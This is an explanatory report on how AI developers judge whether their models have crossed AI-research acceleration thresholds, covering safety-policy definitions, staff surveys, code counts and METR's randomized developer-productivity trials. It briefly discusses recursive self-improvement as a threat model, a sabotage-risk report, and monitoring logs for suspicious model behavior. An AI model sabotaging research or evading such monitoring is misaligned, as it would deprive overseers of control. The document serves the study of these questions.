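# Staff Surveys, Code Counts and Productivity Trials as Evidence for AI Research Acceleration Thresholds

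## What the thresholds ask and what "productivity uplift" can mean

AI companies use their own models to build the next ones. The models write and debug training code, launch experiments and help interpret the results. If this speeds up the research, better models arrive sooner, and those models may speed it up further. Several developers' safety policies therefore define an AI research threshold, a level of AI ability to do or speed up AI research, and set out further precautions or disclosures for when their models reach it.

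There is no direct measure of how much AI speeds up research. Developers and their critics estimate it from staff surveys about productivity, counts of how much code AI writes, and randomized trials in which programmers do some tasks with AI and others without. These methods measure different things, so their numbers can disagree even when all of them are accurate.

### Why developers set them

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) describe a feedback loop in which AI systems improve the software behind AI, and the better systems that result make further improvements. Many copies could work around the clock, as long as there are chips to run them. The paper adds that the evidence for a strong loop is limited, and that scarce computing power or the difficulty of fitting AI into real work could weaken it. Its concern is that other things might not speed up alongside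 the models. Safety research may lag because safety is harder to measure than capability. Governments and workers already need years to adjust to a new technology. Researchers who hand over most of the hands-on work may lose the knowledge of the code that they need to catch an AI's mistakes.

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, gave a similar reason when it added its threshold in October 2024, saying that AI development might move faster than the company's ability to evaluate the risks. It now adds that faster AI research could bring on the other dangers it plans for, including weapons, in quick succession. This threshold therefore differs from one for, say, help with biological weapons, because crossing it reduces the time left to prepare for later dangers rather than causing harm directly.

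### Replacing researchers, or doubling the pace

Developers have written these thresholds in two forms: a replacement test, which checks whether AI could do the job of a researcher at a stated level, and a pace test, which checks whether AI progress has sped up by a stated factor.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a replacement test and a pace test, and meeting either is enough to cross the threshold. The replacement test is met if models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at no more than about five times the cost. The pace test is met if Anthropic were to "observe or expect double the rate of progress" in AI capabilities, with AI as a likely cause. Both tests come from version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect on July 8, 2026, and which Anthropic (2026) still listed as the newest version on December 2.

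The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant, relative to how they worked in 2024. The Critical level has a replacement test, which is a "superhuman research-scientist" agent, and a pace test, which is a full generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critique from May 2026, objects that OpenAI gives no criterion for distinguishing such an agent from today's systems, which are already superhuman at narrow tasks. OpenAI does not deploy a model at the High level until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk, and at the Critical level it also requires safeguards during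 development. OpenAI (2026) said in May that the framework was still the foundation of its approach.

Google DeepMind split its threshold the same way in the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. One level covers models that have sped up AI development substantially beyond historical rates. The other covers models that could fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at comparable cost. Unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, Google DeepMind did not put a number on the speed-up.

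The two forms require different evidence. An evaluator can test whether a single model could replace a researcher by giving it a researcher's work. A pace test requires a trend across several models, a baseline, and an argument about the cause. Passing one test does not imply passing the other. A company could double its pace with models that cannot replace anyone, because they make existing staff much more effective. It could also have a model that does a researcher's whole job and see little change in pace, because a shortage of chips still limits how many experiments it can run.

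### Anthropic's move to the factor of 2

Anthropic's 2024 threshold already included both forms. A model would cross it if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level remote-only Researcher at Anthropic", or if it caused a dramatic acceleration in "effective scaling", which combines growth in computing power with gains in efficiency. In March 2025 Anthropic split these into two levels with separate safeguards. The entry-level test, the lower of the two, was the first to run into problems.

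In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the entry-level threshold, but conceded that this was getting harder to determine confidently and required judgments "more subjective than we would like." It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway, so that safety would not depend on those judgments alone. Two weeks later it rewrote the whole policy, dropping the entry-level researcher threshold and redefining the pace threshold as compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one.

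Readers could take that phrase to mean doubled progress or doubled researcher productivity. In April Anthropic settled on doubled progress, and the current policy includes a worked example. Suppose that in a normal year computing power for training triples and the efficiency of the algorithms also triples, for a combined 9-fold gain. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years of progress into one. Because the gains multiply, that is a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold, rather than 18-fold. Anthropic warns in the same note that doubling the inputs to research doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress.

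Anthropic compares the current pace with the pace it would expect if AI contributed little to the research, and with the fastest pace it has seen over at least three model generations without such contributions. The doubling must hold against both baselines. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or chips, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues.

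Anthropic added that last condition in July 2026 to address the case where AI greatly speeds up research but progress from other sources slows by as much, leaving the overall pace flat. Anthropic decided that this would not count as crossing the threshold, since the two effects might continue to cancel out. It says the threshold should capture the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement (AI that keeps speeding up its own development) and admits that this "has proven difficult to operationalize."

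METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, calls this an early-warning threshold in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The name fits what follows from crossing it, which is mostly preparation. Anthropic plans to:

- fund ambitious, unconventional research projects on securing its systems against the best-resourced attackers;
- keep central logs of all critical AI development work and have AI search them for security threats and for suspicious behavior by staff or by models;
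- assess its models' alignment systematically, including by examining their internal workings;
- get its own testers to find more ways around its safeguards than the outside participants in its bug bounty programs can;
- publish its progress on all of this in risk reports, with at least one qualified outside party reviewing them.

None of this obliges Anthropic to stop training or releasing models, but two other commitments could require it to delay. If Anthropic has a model past the threshold, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it will delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors at that level can already make such an argument, it will match their overall risk reduction, and delay until it can. Anthropic recommends considerably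 more for the industry, including protection against developers' own most privileged insiders, but it does not promise to follow those recommendations unilaterally.

### Why benchmarks stopped being enough

A set of research tasks is a natural first check of whether a model can replace an entry-level researcher. A model that fails tasks a junior researcher handles easily cannot replace one. Once models score near the top of the benchmark ("saturate" it), the tasks no longer distinguish a model that can do the job from one that can only do the tasks, and the developer loses its simplest argument that the model is below the threshold.

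In 2026, Anthropic's best task-based evaluations of AI research saturated, and the company rated the risk as low with less conviction than before, according to a cybersecurity blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Other measures had not saturated. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the same document, Mowshowitz cites a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers. An unreleased model scored 62.8%, up from 54.8% for Claude Mythos Preview, the company's strongest model that spring. METR has also found capabilities harder to measure. Its November update on its evaluations, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), includes the phrase "getting harder to measure" in its full title.

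Harder benchmarks would only partly help. Chan and colleagues note that existing ones mostly cover software engineering and leave out much of research, such as coming up with ideas and choosing among them. It is also unclear how well a high score predicts faster work inside a company, where people have to explain the task, check the output and fit it into a large codebase. And a pace test concerns what happens at the company over months, which no benchmark of a single model can measure.

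So developers turned to the workplace, where they can ask employees how much AI helps them and count what the models do. Chan and colleagues list staff surveys, which take far less work than a randomized trial, among the more straightforward measures for a company to collect. Unlike an exam question, however, "how much more productive are you?" has several right answers.

### Five numbers for one team

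Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* grew out of this problem. Anthropic had reported a fourfold productivity uplift from a survey about Mythos Preview, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, could not tell what the four was a multiple of. Its essay separates several meanings. With two more that matter for the thresholds, there are five quantities to keep apart:

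- **Speed uplift**: how many times longer the work a person now does would take without AI.
- **Value uplift**: how many times more valuable a person's total output is with AI than without it.
- **Serial labor acceleration**: the factor by which all staff would have to work faster, without AI, to match what they achieve with it.
- **Progress acceleration**: the factor by which a developer's models improve faster than in a stated earlier period, whatever the cause.
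- **Code share**: the fraction of a company's new code that AI writes.

At a hypothetical AI company, one team develops better training methods, and the rest of the research staff works the same way. Each researcher has a 40-hour week. Twenty hours go on meetings, reading and deciding what to try, which AI does not shorten. Ten hours go on writing code with AI for one round of experiments, work that would take 30 hours by hand. The last ten hours go on extras such as dashboards and small side tests, which would take 70 hours by hand and which nobody would do without AI.

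Doing the same week's work without AI would take 20 + 30 + 70 = 120 hours, so the speed uplift is 120 / 40 = **3**.

If a round of experiments is worth 100 points to the company and the extras are worth 20, the week with AI yields 120 points. Without AI, the researcher would drop the extras and spend all 40 hours on the experiments. A full round takes 50 hours by hand, so the researcher would finish four fifths of it, worth 80 points. The value uplift is 120 / 80, or **1.5**. This is half the speed uplift because AI has led people to take on work that is quick with AI and was not worth doing before, a shift known as task substitution.

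For serial labor acceleration, take the AI away and speed up the people. At double speed each researcher would get through 80 hours' worth of work in a week, enough for 1.6 rounds of experiments. But the company has no more chips than before, and experiments queue for them. Suppose the queue holds the team to 1.2 rounds, or 120 points. That equals the week with AI, so the serial labor acceleration is **2**. (Hiring would be a different comparison again. Redwood Research considers doubling the number of people much less useful than doubling everyone's speed.)

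Progress acceleration depends on the whole company. Suppose two thirds of the improvement in its models used to come from better methods and one third from larger training runs, which is Redwood Research's rough guess for AI in general. Research output is now 1.5 times what it was, so better methods contribute 1.5 × 2/3 = 1. Training runs still grow at the same rate and contribute 1/3, so the models improve about **1.3** times as fast as before.

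If AI's code share is 90%, people write only a tenth of the team's new code, but they aren't necessarily ten times as productive. Half of the team's week never involved code, and some of the code serves dashboards of little value.

| Quantity | The imagined team |
| --- | --- |
| Speed uplift | 3 |
| Value uplift | 1.5 |
| Serial labor acceleration | 2 |
| Progress acceleration | about 1.3 |
| Code share | 90% |

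Two of the numbers reach 2, but the one used in Anthropic's pace test does not. An employee who answers "three times" in a survey may be right about the week's work even if the company's models are improving a third faster.

Progress acceleration can also change while the team's week stays the same. If the company stopped enlarging its training runs, the training-run share would fall to zero and the models would improve at the old pace, a progress acceleration of 1, even though AI was helping as much as before. Anthropic ruled on this case in July. If the company instead bought enough chips to triple the training-run share, progress acceleration would be 2, with AI responsible for only a third of the added pace. The part that AI causes is the AI-attributable acceleration, and Anthropic would have to judge whether a third is "substantially attributable" to automation.

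### Ruling out and showing a crossing

A developer that wants to rule a threshold out has to argue that the acceleration stays below 2 even on a generous reading of the evidence. Showing that a model has crossed the threshold requires an acceleration of at least 2 even on a skeptical reading. Evidence often supports neither conclusion. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's estimate for Anthropic in November 2026 was that capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as before, with a range of about 1.3 to 3, which is too wide to rule out a doubling or establish one.

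The same measurement flaw can matter a lot for one purpose and little for the other. Suppose employees tend to overstate how much AI helps them. If they still report almost no help, the case for a rule-out gets stronger, because the truth is probably lower still. If they report a threefold speed-up, it remains unclear whether the real speed-up is dramatic. But a low answer supports a rule-out only if the survey reaches the people whom AI helps most and its questions concern something connected to the pace of progress.

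A rule-out can also be correct but badly supported. METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. But it found the report's staff survey too small, too coarse and too loosely framed to provide much evidence about that risk. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had only the report's evidence. Other evidence, including its own tests of the model, persuaded it.

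If a developer can't show either that a model has crossed a threshold or that it hasn't, its response depends on where its policy places the burden of proof. Anthropic's 2024 policy called for an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold, so doubt counted against the model. OpenAI gave an example of this approach in cybersecurity when it announced that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" in a new model, which is much weaker than saying that the model has them. Under Anthropic's current wording, the research threshold counts as met once the company determines that it is. To make that determination, Anthropic must observe or expect the doubling itself, but AI's role in it need only be plausible.

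The word "expect" also makes the threshold easier to meet. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that benchmark gains appear only after the research behind them is finished, so a company that waits for a measured doubling decides late. Anthropic relied on this wording in November 2026, when it declared the threshold met because of what it expected from future models. A forecast lets a company act before measurements are available, but outsiders can check it only if they can see what went into it, and Zinner notes that some of Anthropic's forecasts remain unpublished.

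## METR's early-2025 randomized trial of experienced developers

In the first half of 2025, METR ran a randomized trial to measure how AI tools affected the speed of experienced programmers. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports that tasks took 19% longer on average when the programmers could use AI. The programmers believed that AI had saved them time, misjudging its effect on their own work by about 40 percentage points. They mostly used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, roughly a year before Anthropic assessed Opus 4.6, so the 19% is weak evidence about the models in later threshold determinations. The programmers' misjudgment remains more relevant, because AI companies still ask their staff for much the same estimate of AI's effect on their work.

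METR ran the trial with AI research in mind. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) calls the result a snapshot of early-2025 AI in one setting, and the method a promising way to get early warning that AI is automating AI research.

### How the trial worked

METR looked for regular contributors to large open-source projects. Fifty-one filled in a survey of interest, and METR narrowed them down to about 20 with a substantial record on their project. Several dropped out early. Becker and colleagues report that METR also excluded two developers whose projects had paused and one who had cheated extensively. The remaining 16 had worked on their projects for five years on average. These projects included GHC, the main Haskell compiler, and scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library. The average project was about ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code.

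Each developer listed real tasks from their own project, such as bugs to fix and features to add. METR asked them to break large jobs into pieces of two hours or less where they could. The developers forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then assigned the task to "AI allowed" or "AI disallowed". The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. The tasks took two hours on average, and each developer completed between 2 and 28 of them.

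On tasks randomly assigned to allow AI, developers could use any AI tools they liked, or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in chatbot, AI autocomplete and an agent that can search a project, edit files and run commands. METR paid for subscriptions and gave each developer a short live training session. In 44 screen recordings of AI-allowed work, the most common models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its "thinking" version and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On the other tasks, developers could not use generative AI, including autocomplete, but they could still use search engines.

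The developers timed their own active work, both before submitting a change for review and on any revisions the reviewer asked for, but not the time spent waiting for a reviewer. They also typically recorded their screens. Labelers went through 143 hours of these recordings and noted, to within about ten seconds, when a developer was writing code, reading, prompting a model, waiting for it or doing nothing visible.

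METR paid the developers $150 an hour. It considered bonuses for finished tasks, but thought these could lead developers to split up their tasks or lower their standards. Hourly pay gives people little reason to hurry, but the rate was the same with and without AI, so it would distort the comparison only if it slowed people down more in one condition than the other.

### Isolating the effect of AI

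Comparing the tasks a company's programmers did with AI to those they did without it would mix the effect of AI with selection effects. The programmers probably used AI where they expected it to help, and those who use it most may differ from their colleagues in other ways.

Developers in METR's trial worked both with and without AI, so skill, project and pay were the same in both conditions. METR randomly chose the tasks on which AI was allowed, so any initial difference in difficulty was due to chance. Developers defined each task before it was assigned to a condition, which left little room for AI to change what counted as a task. Studies that count lines of code or submitted changes lack this protection, because a programmer with AI may write wordier code, or split one change into three, without getting more done.

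The trial measures the effect of being allowed to use AI, which differs slightly from the effect of using it. Developers did not use AI in 16% of the AI-allowed recordings, and they used it in 3 of the 54 AI-disallowed recordings, at least once apparently by accident. Both make the two conditions more alike, so they would tend to shrink the measured effect.

Chance also left the AI-allowed tasks slightly harder. Developers had forecast that these would take 116 minutes on average without AI, compared with 106 minutes for the rest. In the raw averages, AI-allowed tasks took 34% longer, and some of that reflects their difficulty. To correct for it, Becker and colleagues fitted this equation:

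log(*T*) = *α* + *β* × *A* + *δ* × log(*F*) + *ε*

Here *T* is the time a task took, and *F* is the developer's forecast of the time without AI. *A* is 1 if the coin flip allowed AI and 0 if it didn't. *α* and *δ* are fitted constants, and *ε* is the unexplained variation. Developers made their forecasts before the coin flip, so the assignment can't have influenced *F*. The coefficient *β* compares AI-allowed and AI-disallowed tasks with the same forecast time. Because the equation uses logarithms, *β* describes a ratio of times, and the proportional change in time is exp(*β*) − 1.

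A 19% increase corresponds to a *β* of about 0.174. METR (2026) later gave the confidence interval as 2% to 39%, which implies a standard error of about 0.08 for *β*. The data are therefore consistent with anything from almost no slowdown to a large one.

### What people believed

| Group | Change in task time with AI |
| --- | --- |
| Developers, forecast before the tasks | 24% shorter |
| Developers, estimate after the study | 20% shorter |
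| 34 economics experts, forecast | 39% shorter |
| 54 machine-learning experts, forecast | 38% shorter |
| Measured | 19% longer |

The developers' forecast comes from their predictions for individual tasks. Across all 246 tasks, they expected to need about 85 minutes per task with AI and 112 without, or 24% less time with AI. The later estimate comes from one exit survey question, which asked developers how much AI had changed their completion times, with 2 meaning twice as fast and 0.5 meaning twice as slow. Becker and colleagues averaged the replies, giving more weight to developers who had completed more tasks, and arrived at 20% less time.

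Developers' estimates after the study differed from the measured change in completion time by 19 − (−20) = 39 percentage points, and their forecasts beforehand differed by 43 points. A 20% cut in time would mean working 1 / 0.80 = 1.25 times as fast with AI, but the measured 19% increase means they worked 1 / 1.19 ≈ 0.84 times as fast. They therefore overestimated their relative speed by a factor of about 1.5.

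The trial shows that experienced people can be wrong about whether AI tools speed them up or slow them down, even after many hours of using them. But dividing every survey result by 1.5 would be a mistake. That figure comes from 16 people using one generation of tools, and nothing in the trial suggests that the error stays the same when AI helps more or the work is different.

The statistical evidence for the gap is also stronger than the evidence for the slowdown. If the true slowdown were only 2%, the bottom of the interval, developers would still have been off by 22 points. METR (2025) considered leading with the overestimate for this reason, and because it expected that finding to hold in more settings, but it chose to headline the slowdown. METR was confident that it had measured a real effect, and the result was in some tension with its earlier research on how long a task AI can complete.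 Many of its researchers already believed that AI was advancing quickly, and METR worried that playing down a contrary result would mislead people if those beliefs were wrong.

The outside experts' forecasts were less accurate than the developers'. METR gave all the experts a detailed description of the trial and offered them up to $50, or in some cases $100, for an accurate forecast. The machine-learning experts came from frontier AI companies and leading universities. None of the 54 predicted a slowdown, according to the statistics that Becker and colleagues published. The economists' predictions ranged from 80% less time to 82% more.

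The developers' forecasts of how long tasks would take still tracked the actual times, with correlations of about 0.6. On the third of tasks where they forecast the greatest time savings, AI did not slow them down, and the slowdown grew as the forecast savings shrank. So the developers could roughly rank tasks by how much AI would help, even though they were far off about the average effect. A staff survey might likewise be better for identifying which work AI helps most than for estimating a single multiplier.

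### Why AI may have slowed them down

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations. They found evidence for five, evidence against six, and no clear evidence either way for the other ten. Much of this analysis splits an already small sample into smaller groups, and they call it speculative.

Overoptimism about AI is one of the five factors that likely contributed to the slowdown. Developers were free to stop using AI, so in principle it should not have slowed them down. But if they didn't notice the slowdown, they had no reason to stop.

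Developers' familiarity with the code may also have contributed to the slowdown. Before each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI, developers rated their experience with that type of task and how much they would need to look things up. AI slowed them more on tasks they knew well and could do largely from memory. One developer, new to a feature of the version-control system Git, thought that AI had saved three hours. Another said that for the maintainer of a specialized part of a project, "there is no way agent mode can do better than me." The evidence for this explanation is moderate, and METR collected these ratings for only the latter half of the tasks.

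The projects were also large and old, and much of what their maintainers know about them is unwritten. Developers described models editing unrelated parts of a file, or working like a new contributor who doesn't know where a change belongs. One said that a certain line had to stay because of an unusual backward-compatibility case, which the model had no information about. These explanations rest mainly on what developers said, since the trial was not designed to compare large projects with small ones.

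How developers handled the AI's output is more direct evidence about its reliability. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions in Cursor. Three quarters said they read every line of AI-written code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to it. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then threw the result away and did the work by hand. In the recordings, developers with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information. But they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and 4% waiting for it. They also spent time writing prompts and were idle somewhat more.

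The projects' quality standards made the clean-up harder. Maintainers expect working code, tests, documentation and consistent formatting. METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes a separate test in which an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two of the trial's projects without human help. Its code passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time. METR staff then reviewed 15 of the submissions and found none that a project could accept without changes. Four of the 15 had passed the maintainers' tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three lacked proper documentation.

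METR estimated that the 15 submissions needed 42 minutes of repair on average, while the original maintainers had taken 1.3 hours to do the tasks from scratch. Taken literally, these estimates would mean that AI saved time, so repair work alone doesn't explain the slowdown. But they are very rough and leave out the time a developer spends prompting the agent and waiting for it.

### Objections and replies

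The trial had only sixteen developers, and METR didn't draw them at random from a larger group. Becker and colleagues reply that they find a similar slowdown when they estimate it in other ways, including with methods that allow for similarities among one developer's tasks. One method, which resamples both developers and tasks, gives a somewhat wider confidence interval. Since the original interval starts only two percentage points above zero, the evidence that AI slowed people down at all is fairly weak. A large average speed-up is much harder to reconcile with the data. Becker and colleagues estimate that three quarters of the developers were slower with AI, though the estimate for any one developer is much less certain than the average.

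Developers timed themselves, so their beliefs about AI could also have biased the times they reported. But on tasks with both self-reported times and recordings, AI-allowed work took 24% longer by the reported times and 25% longer by the length of the recordings. Unfinished tasks are another possible source of bias, since developers might have abandoned hard tasks when they couldn't use AI. They failed to complete seven AI-disallowed and six AI-allowed tasks that they had committed to. Among developers who completed all their tasks, the slowdown was 21%.

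The trial found little evidence that inexperience with the tools caused the slowdown. Nearly all the developers had used chatbots such as ChatGPT, but only 44% had used Cursor. Becker and colleagues found that AI slowed developers with Cursor experience about as much as those without it. Excluding up to the first eight AI-allowed tasks for each developer also made little difference.

The best evidence for a learning curve came from one developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience, who took about 25% less time with AI. After publication, a second developer told METR that they had misreported their experience and had used Cursor for over 100 hours before the study. AI had slowed that developer down, and including their tasks moves the estimated effect of AI for experienced users to roughly zero. With only two people in the group, the trial can't settle whether much more practice would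 help.

One participant, Quentin Anthony, put more weight on how people use the tools. The Decoder (2025) reports Anthony's advice to start new chats often, pick models for their strengths and set firm limits on time spent with them. Anthony uses Gemini to understand code and Claude to restructure and debug it, and prefers direct access to the models over editor plug-ins, which give less control over what is included in the model's input. The trial did not test this advice, but if such habits matter a great deal, developers could get faster without any improvement in the models.

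Being in the study may have changed how developers worked. Several said they sometimes used AI more than was useful because they were in an experiment. Those who reported experimenting with AI or using it as much as possible slowed down somewhat more than those who used it normally, but Becker and colleagues did not consider the difference clear.

Developers may also have done more, or enjoyed the work more, with AI. They wrote 47% more code per forecast hour of work when they could use AI, though the difference could easily be chance. Some found the work less effortful with AI, which is a benefit even if the task takes longer, and 69% kept using Cursor after the study. However, developers who said that AI had led them to expand their tasks slowed down less than the others, the opposite of what one would expect if extra work explained the slowdown.

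Becker and colleagues largely agree with the objection that the setting was unusual. Their developers knew their projects far better than most programmers know the code they work on. The researchers write that the results are consistent with AI greatly speeding up work on small new projects or unfamiliar code. They also acknowledge that people who rely heavily on AI may have been less willing to take part. Nobody raised this during recruitment, but one developer said afterward that they were unlikely to join another such study because they didn't want to give up AI for half their work.

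### What the trial did not measure

The trial did not study staff at a frontier AI company working on the company's own systems. Some of their work, such as maintaining a large training codebase they know well, probably resembles the trial's tasks, but some, such as writing a short script for a one-off experiment, does not. The 19% slowdown can't be applied to a company without knowing how its staff divide their time between these two kinds of work.

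The trial timed changes to software and did not test whether AI helps people choose a research idea, design an experiment or interpret the results. METR listed relevance to AI development as a bonus when recruiting projects, and ten of the 246 tasks came from GPT-NeoX, a library for training large language models, but these were also software changes. Even within software, the trial left out reviewing other people's changes and discussing designs.

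Fixing the tasks in advance, which protects the comparison, also leaves out most task substitution, so the trial does not measure value uplift.

Developers used Cursor's agent or its predecessor in 55% of AI-allowed tasks, but they directed and checked the work themselves, so the trial also did not test autonomous agents. A company that leaves many agents running while its staff do something else would need to measure more than the hours of human work per task.

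Becker and colleagues warned in 2025 that better models might soon speed up the same developers on the same projects. METR began repeating the trial with newer tools that August, but many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI.

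## The late-2025 repeat and why no-AI comparisons became hard

METR began its second trial in August 2025, as open-source programmers were adopting agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which can work through a whole programming task from a written request. The new estimates suggested that AI sped developers up, but METR concluded that they were unreliable, mainly because developers were reluctant to work without AI. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes the data as "only very weak evidence" of how much more AI was speeding developers up than in early 2025.

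The trial had 57 developers, with a median of ten years' experience. Ten had taken part in the first trial, and the 47 newcomers came from a wider range of projects, some of them small or new. Together, the developers supplied more than 800 tasks from 143 code repositories. The procedure was much the same, but METR paid $50 an hour instead of $150.

### Two estimates, both consistent with no effect

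| Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First trial (16) | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning (10) | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new (47) | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The returning developers worked about 1.2 times as fast with AI, and the newcomers 1.04 times. Both confidence intervals include zero effect, so chance could account for either result. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, corrects online posts that presented the returning developers' 18% speedup as the new study's finding. That figure comes from ten people, and the estimate for the other 47 is much closer to zero.

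The change from 19% longer to 18% shorter is still striking because the ten returning developers all came from the group that AI had slowed down. But the later figure excludes six of the original sixteen, who may have differed from the ten who came back.

The newcomers gained less, even though their projects were smaller and newer and the first trial suggested that AI helps least in large, old projects that the developer knows well. This difference may be chance, because the two intervals overlap heavily.

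METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, makes a stronger claim than the February post. It says the new data suggest that recent models cause "material acceleration", but also calls the trial method "now unreliable". The measured times alone don't justify that much confidence in a speed-up. METR also relies on its conversations with participants and on an argument about which developers and tasks were missing from the trial.

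### Missing developers and withheld tasks

Some developers never joined because taking part meant giving up AI on about half the tasks, and those who expected AI to help them most had the most reason to decline. This reluctance also appeared outside METR's pool. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), a study of experienced developers' use of agents, opens with a survey response from someone with 20 years in the field who would never "go back to coding by hand".

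Others joined but withheld some tasks. When METR (2026) surveyed participants, 30% to 50% said they were not submitting some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided any task that would take two hours with AI and twenty without, saying, "I will feel so painful if the task is decided as AI-disallowed." Another compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber.

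Random assignment can't fix this, because developers choose which tasks to submit before the tasks are randomized. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take four hours without AI. AI cuts the time for six of them by 5%, to 3.8 hours each, and for the other four by 80%, to 0.8 hours each. All ten would take 40 hours without AI and 26 with it, a 35% reduction. If the developer withholds the four tasks that AI helps most, the trial includes only the other six, which take 24 hours without AI and 22.8 with it. Even with perfect randomization and timing, the trial would measure a 5% reduction.

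In METR's trial, only a minority of developers said they withheld tasks. In a hypothetical trial, ten developers have the same ten tasks each, and four of them withhold the tasks that AI speeds up. The trial would then measure a 26% reduction in task time. If five more developers refuse to take part because AI saves them 80% of the time on eight of their ten tasks, the true reduction across all fifteen is 45%, but the trial still measures 26%.

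| Invented case | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One developer, all ten tasks | 40 | 26 | −35% |
| Same developer, six submitted tasks | 24 | 22.8 | −5% |
| Ten developers, four withholding tasks | 336 | 247.2 | −26% |
| Fifteen developers, all their tasks | 600 | 330 | −45% |

More participants would not have corrected for selection, because a larger sample reduces only the error due to chance. If the same kinds of people and tasks stay away, the estimate stays biased while its confidence interval narrows. The intervals make no allowance for selection, so they can't put an upper limit on the speed-up. The most favorable end of the returning developers' interval, 38% less time, corresponds to working 1.6 times as fast, but a company couldn't cite that as evidence that AI makes programmers less than twice as fast.

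METR thinks its estimates probably understate the speed-up. That follows only if developers can tell which tasks AI helps with most. In the first trial they roughly could, even though they were badly wrong about the average effect. If they still can, the tasks they withheld were ones where AI would have saved more time, though perhaps not as much as they thought.

METR believes that developers stayed away or withheld tasks mainly because they expected more from AI, but it acknowledges that cutting the pay rate by two thirds probably contributed. The tools and the pay changed together, so the trial can't separate the two causes. If pay mattered a lot, a larger budget could fix part of the problem.

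### Unfinished tasks, uneven quality and parallel agents

METR considered the remaining problems less severe. Some developers were less likely to finish a task when they had to work without AI, and one finished none of their no-AI tasks. In the first trial, developers left similar numbers of tasks unfinished with and without AI. If people abandon the hardest no-AI tasks, the ones they complete are easier than average, which makes working without AI look faster than it is.

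Developers also reported that work done with AI differed in quality. They might write more or less documentation, add more or fewer tests, or produce better or worse code. The direction of this bias is unclear. Extra tests written with AI take time that counts against AI in the trial, even if the project benefits. Poor code saves time now but may take more time to fix later. Some developers also chose different kinds of tasks to suit agents' strengths, so the time saved may not reflect an equal gain in value.

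Task times became harder to interpret when developers worked on something else while an agent ran. For example, a developer might give agents two tasks that would each take 90 minutes by hand, then spend an hour switching between them until both are finished. If the developer logs 60 minutes for each task, the measured saving is 33% per task. But the two tasks together took only one hour of the developer's time, or 30 minutes each, so the real saving is 67%. Logging only the minutes of active attention would come closer, but people who switch constantly between agents can't easily track those minutes.

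Even with perfect timekeeping, a trial in which people complete tasks one at a time would miss some of the benefit of running several agents at once. A developer might gain little from using one agent on a single task but a lot from running four agents on four tasks. METR randomized separate tasks, so its design was poorly suited to measuring a change in how someone organizes a whole day.

### How much the effect varied

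*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, by the blogger TFD (2026), uses METR's published trial data to look for differences that the averages might hide. TFD estimates that AI reduced task time by 6% across the whole sample. The estimated reduction was 12% on tasks where developers had forecast, before the coin flip, that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the others. This gives some support to METR's suspicion that AI would have sped up the withheld tasks more.

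TFD fits a model in which each developer has their own baseline speed and their own AI effect. The average reduction in this model is 7%, and the largest for any developer is 25%.

TFD also tries a rough adjustment for selection. It assumes that half the tasks and half the developers are missing, and that AI would have helped them about as much as it helped those near the top of the observed range. This raises the estimated reduction to 20%.

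TFD acknowledges that this analysis is exploratory. A first attempt using the raw difference between the two forecasts gave odd results, and TFD then chose the one-hour cutoff partly because it produced a larger gap between the groups. The post focuses on central estimates and doesn't calculate their uncertainty, so the difference between 12% and 5% could be noise. For the 20% figure, TFD deliberately chose assumptions that favor a large effect, and it warns that the figure is not a best guess and can't truly correct for data that nobody collected.

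The true figure could also be higher than 20%, because the calculation assumes that the missing tasks resemble the most AI-friendly tasks in the sample. The developer who avoided tasks that take two hours with AI and twenty without was describing a 90% reduction. If that is accurate, some withheld tasks were far outside the range that TFD could observe.

### Alternatives to the original design

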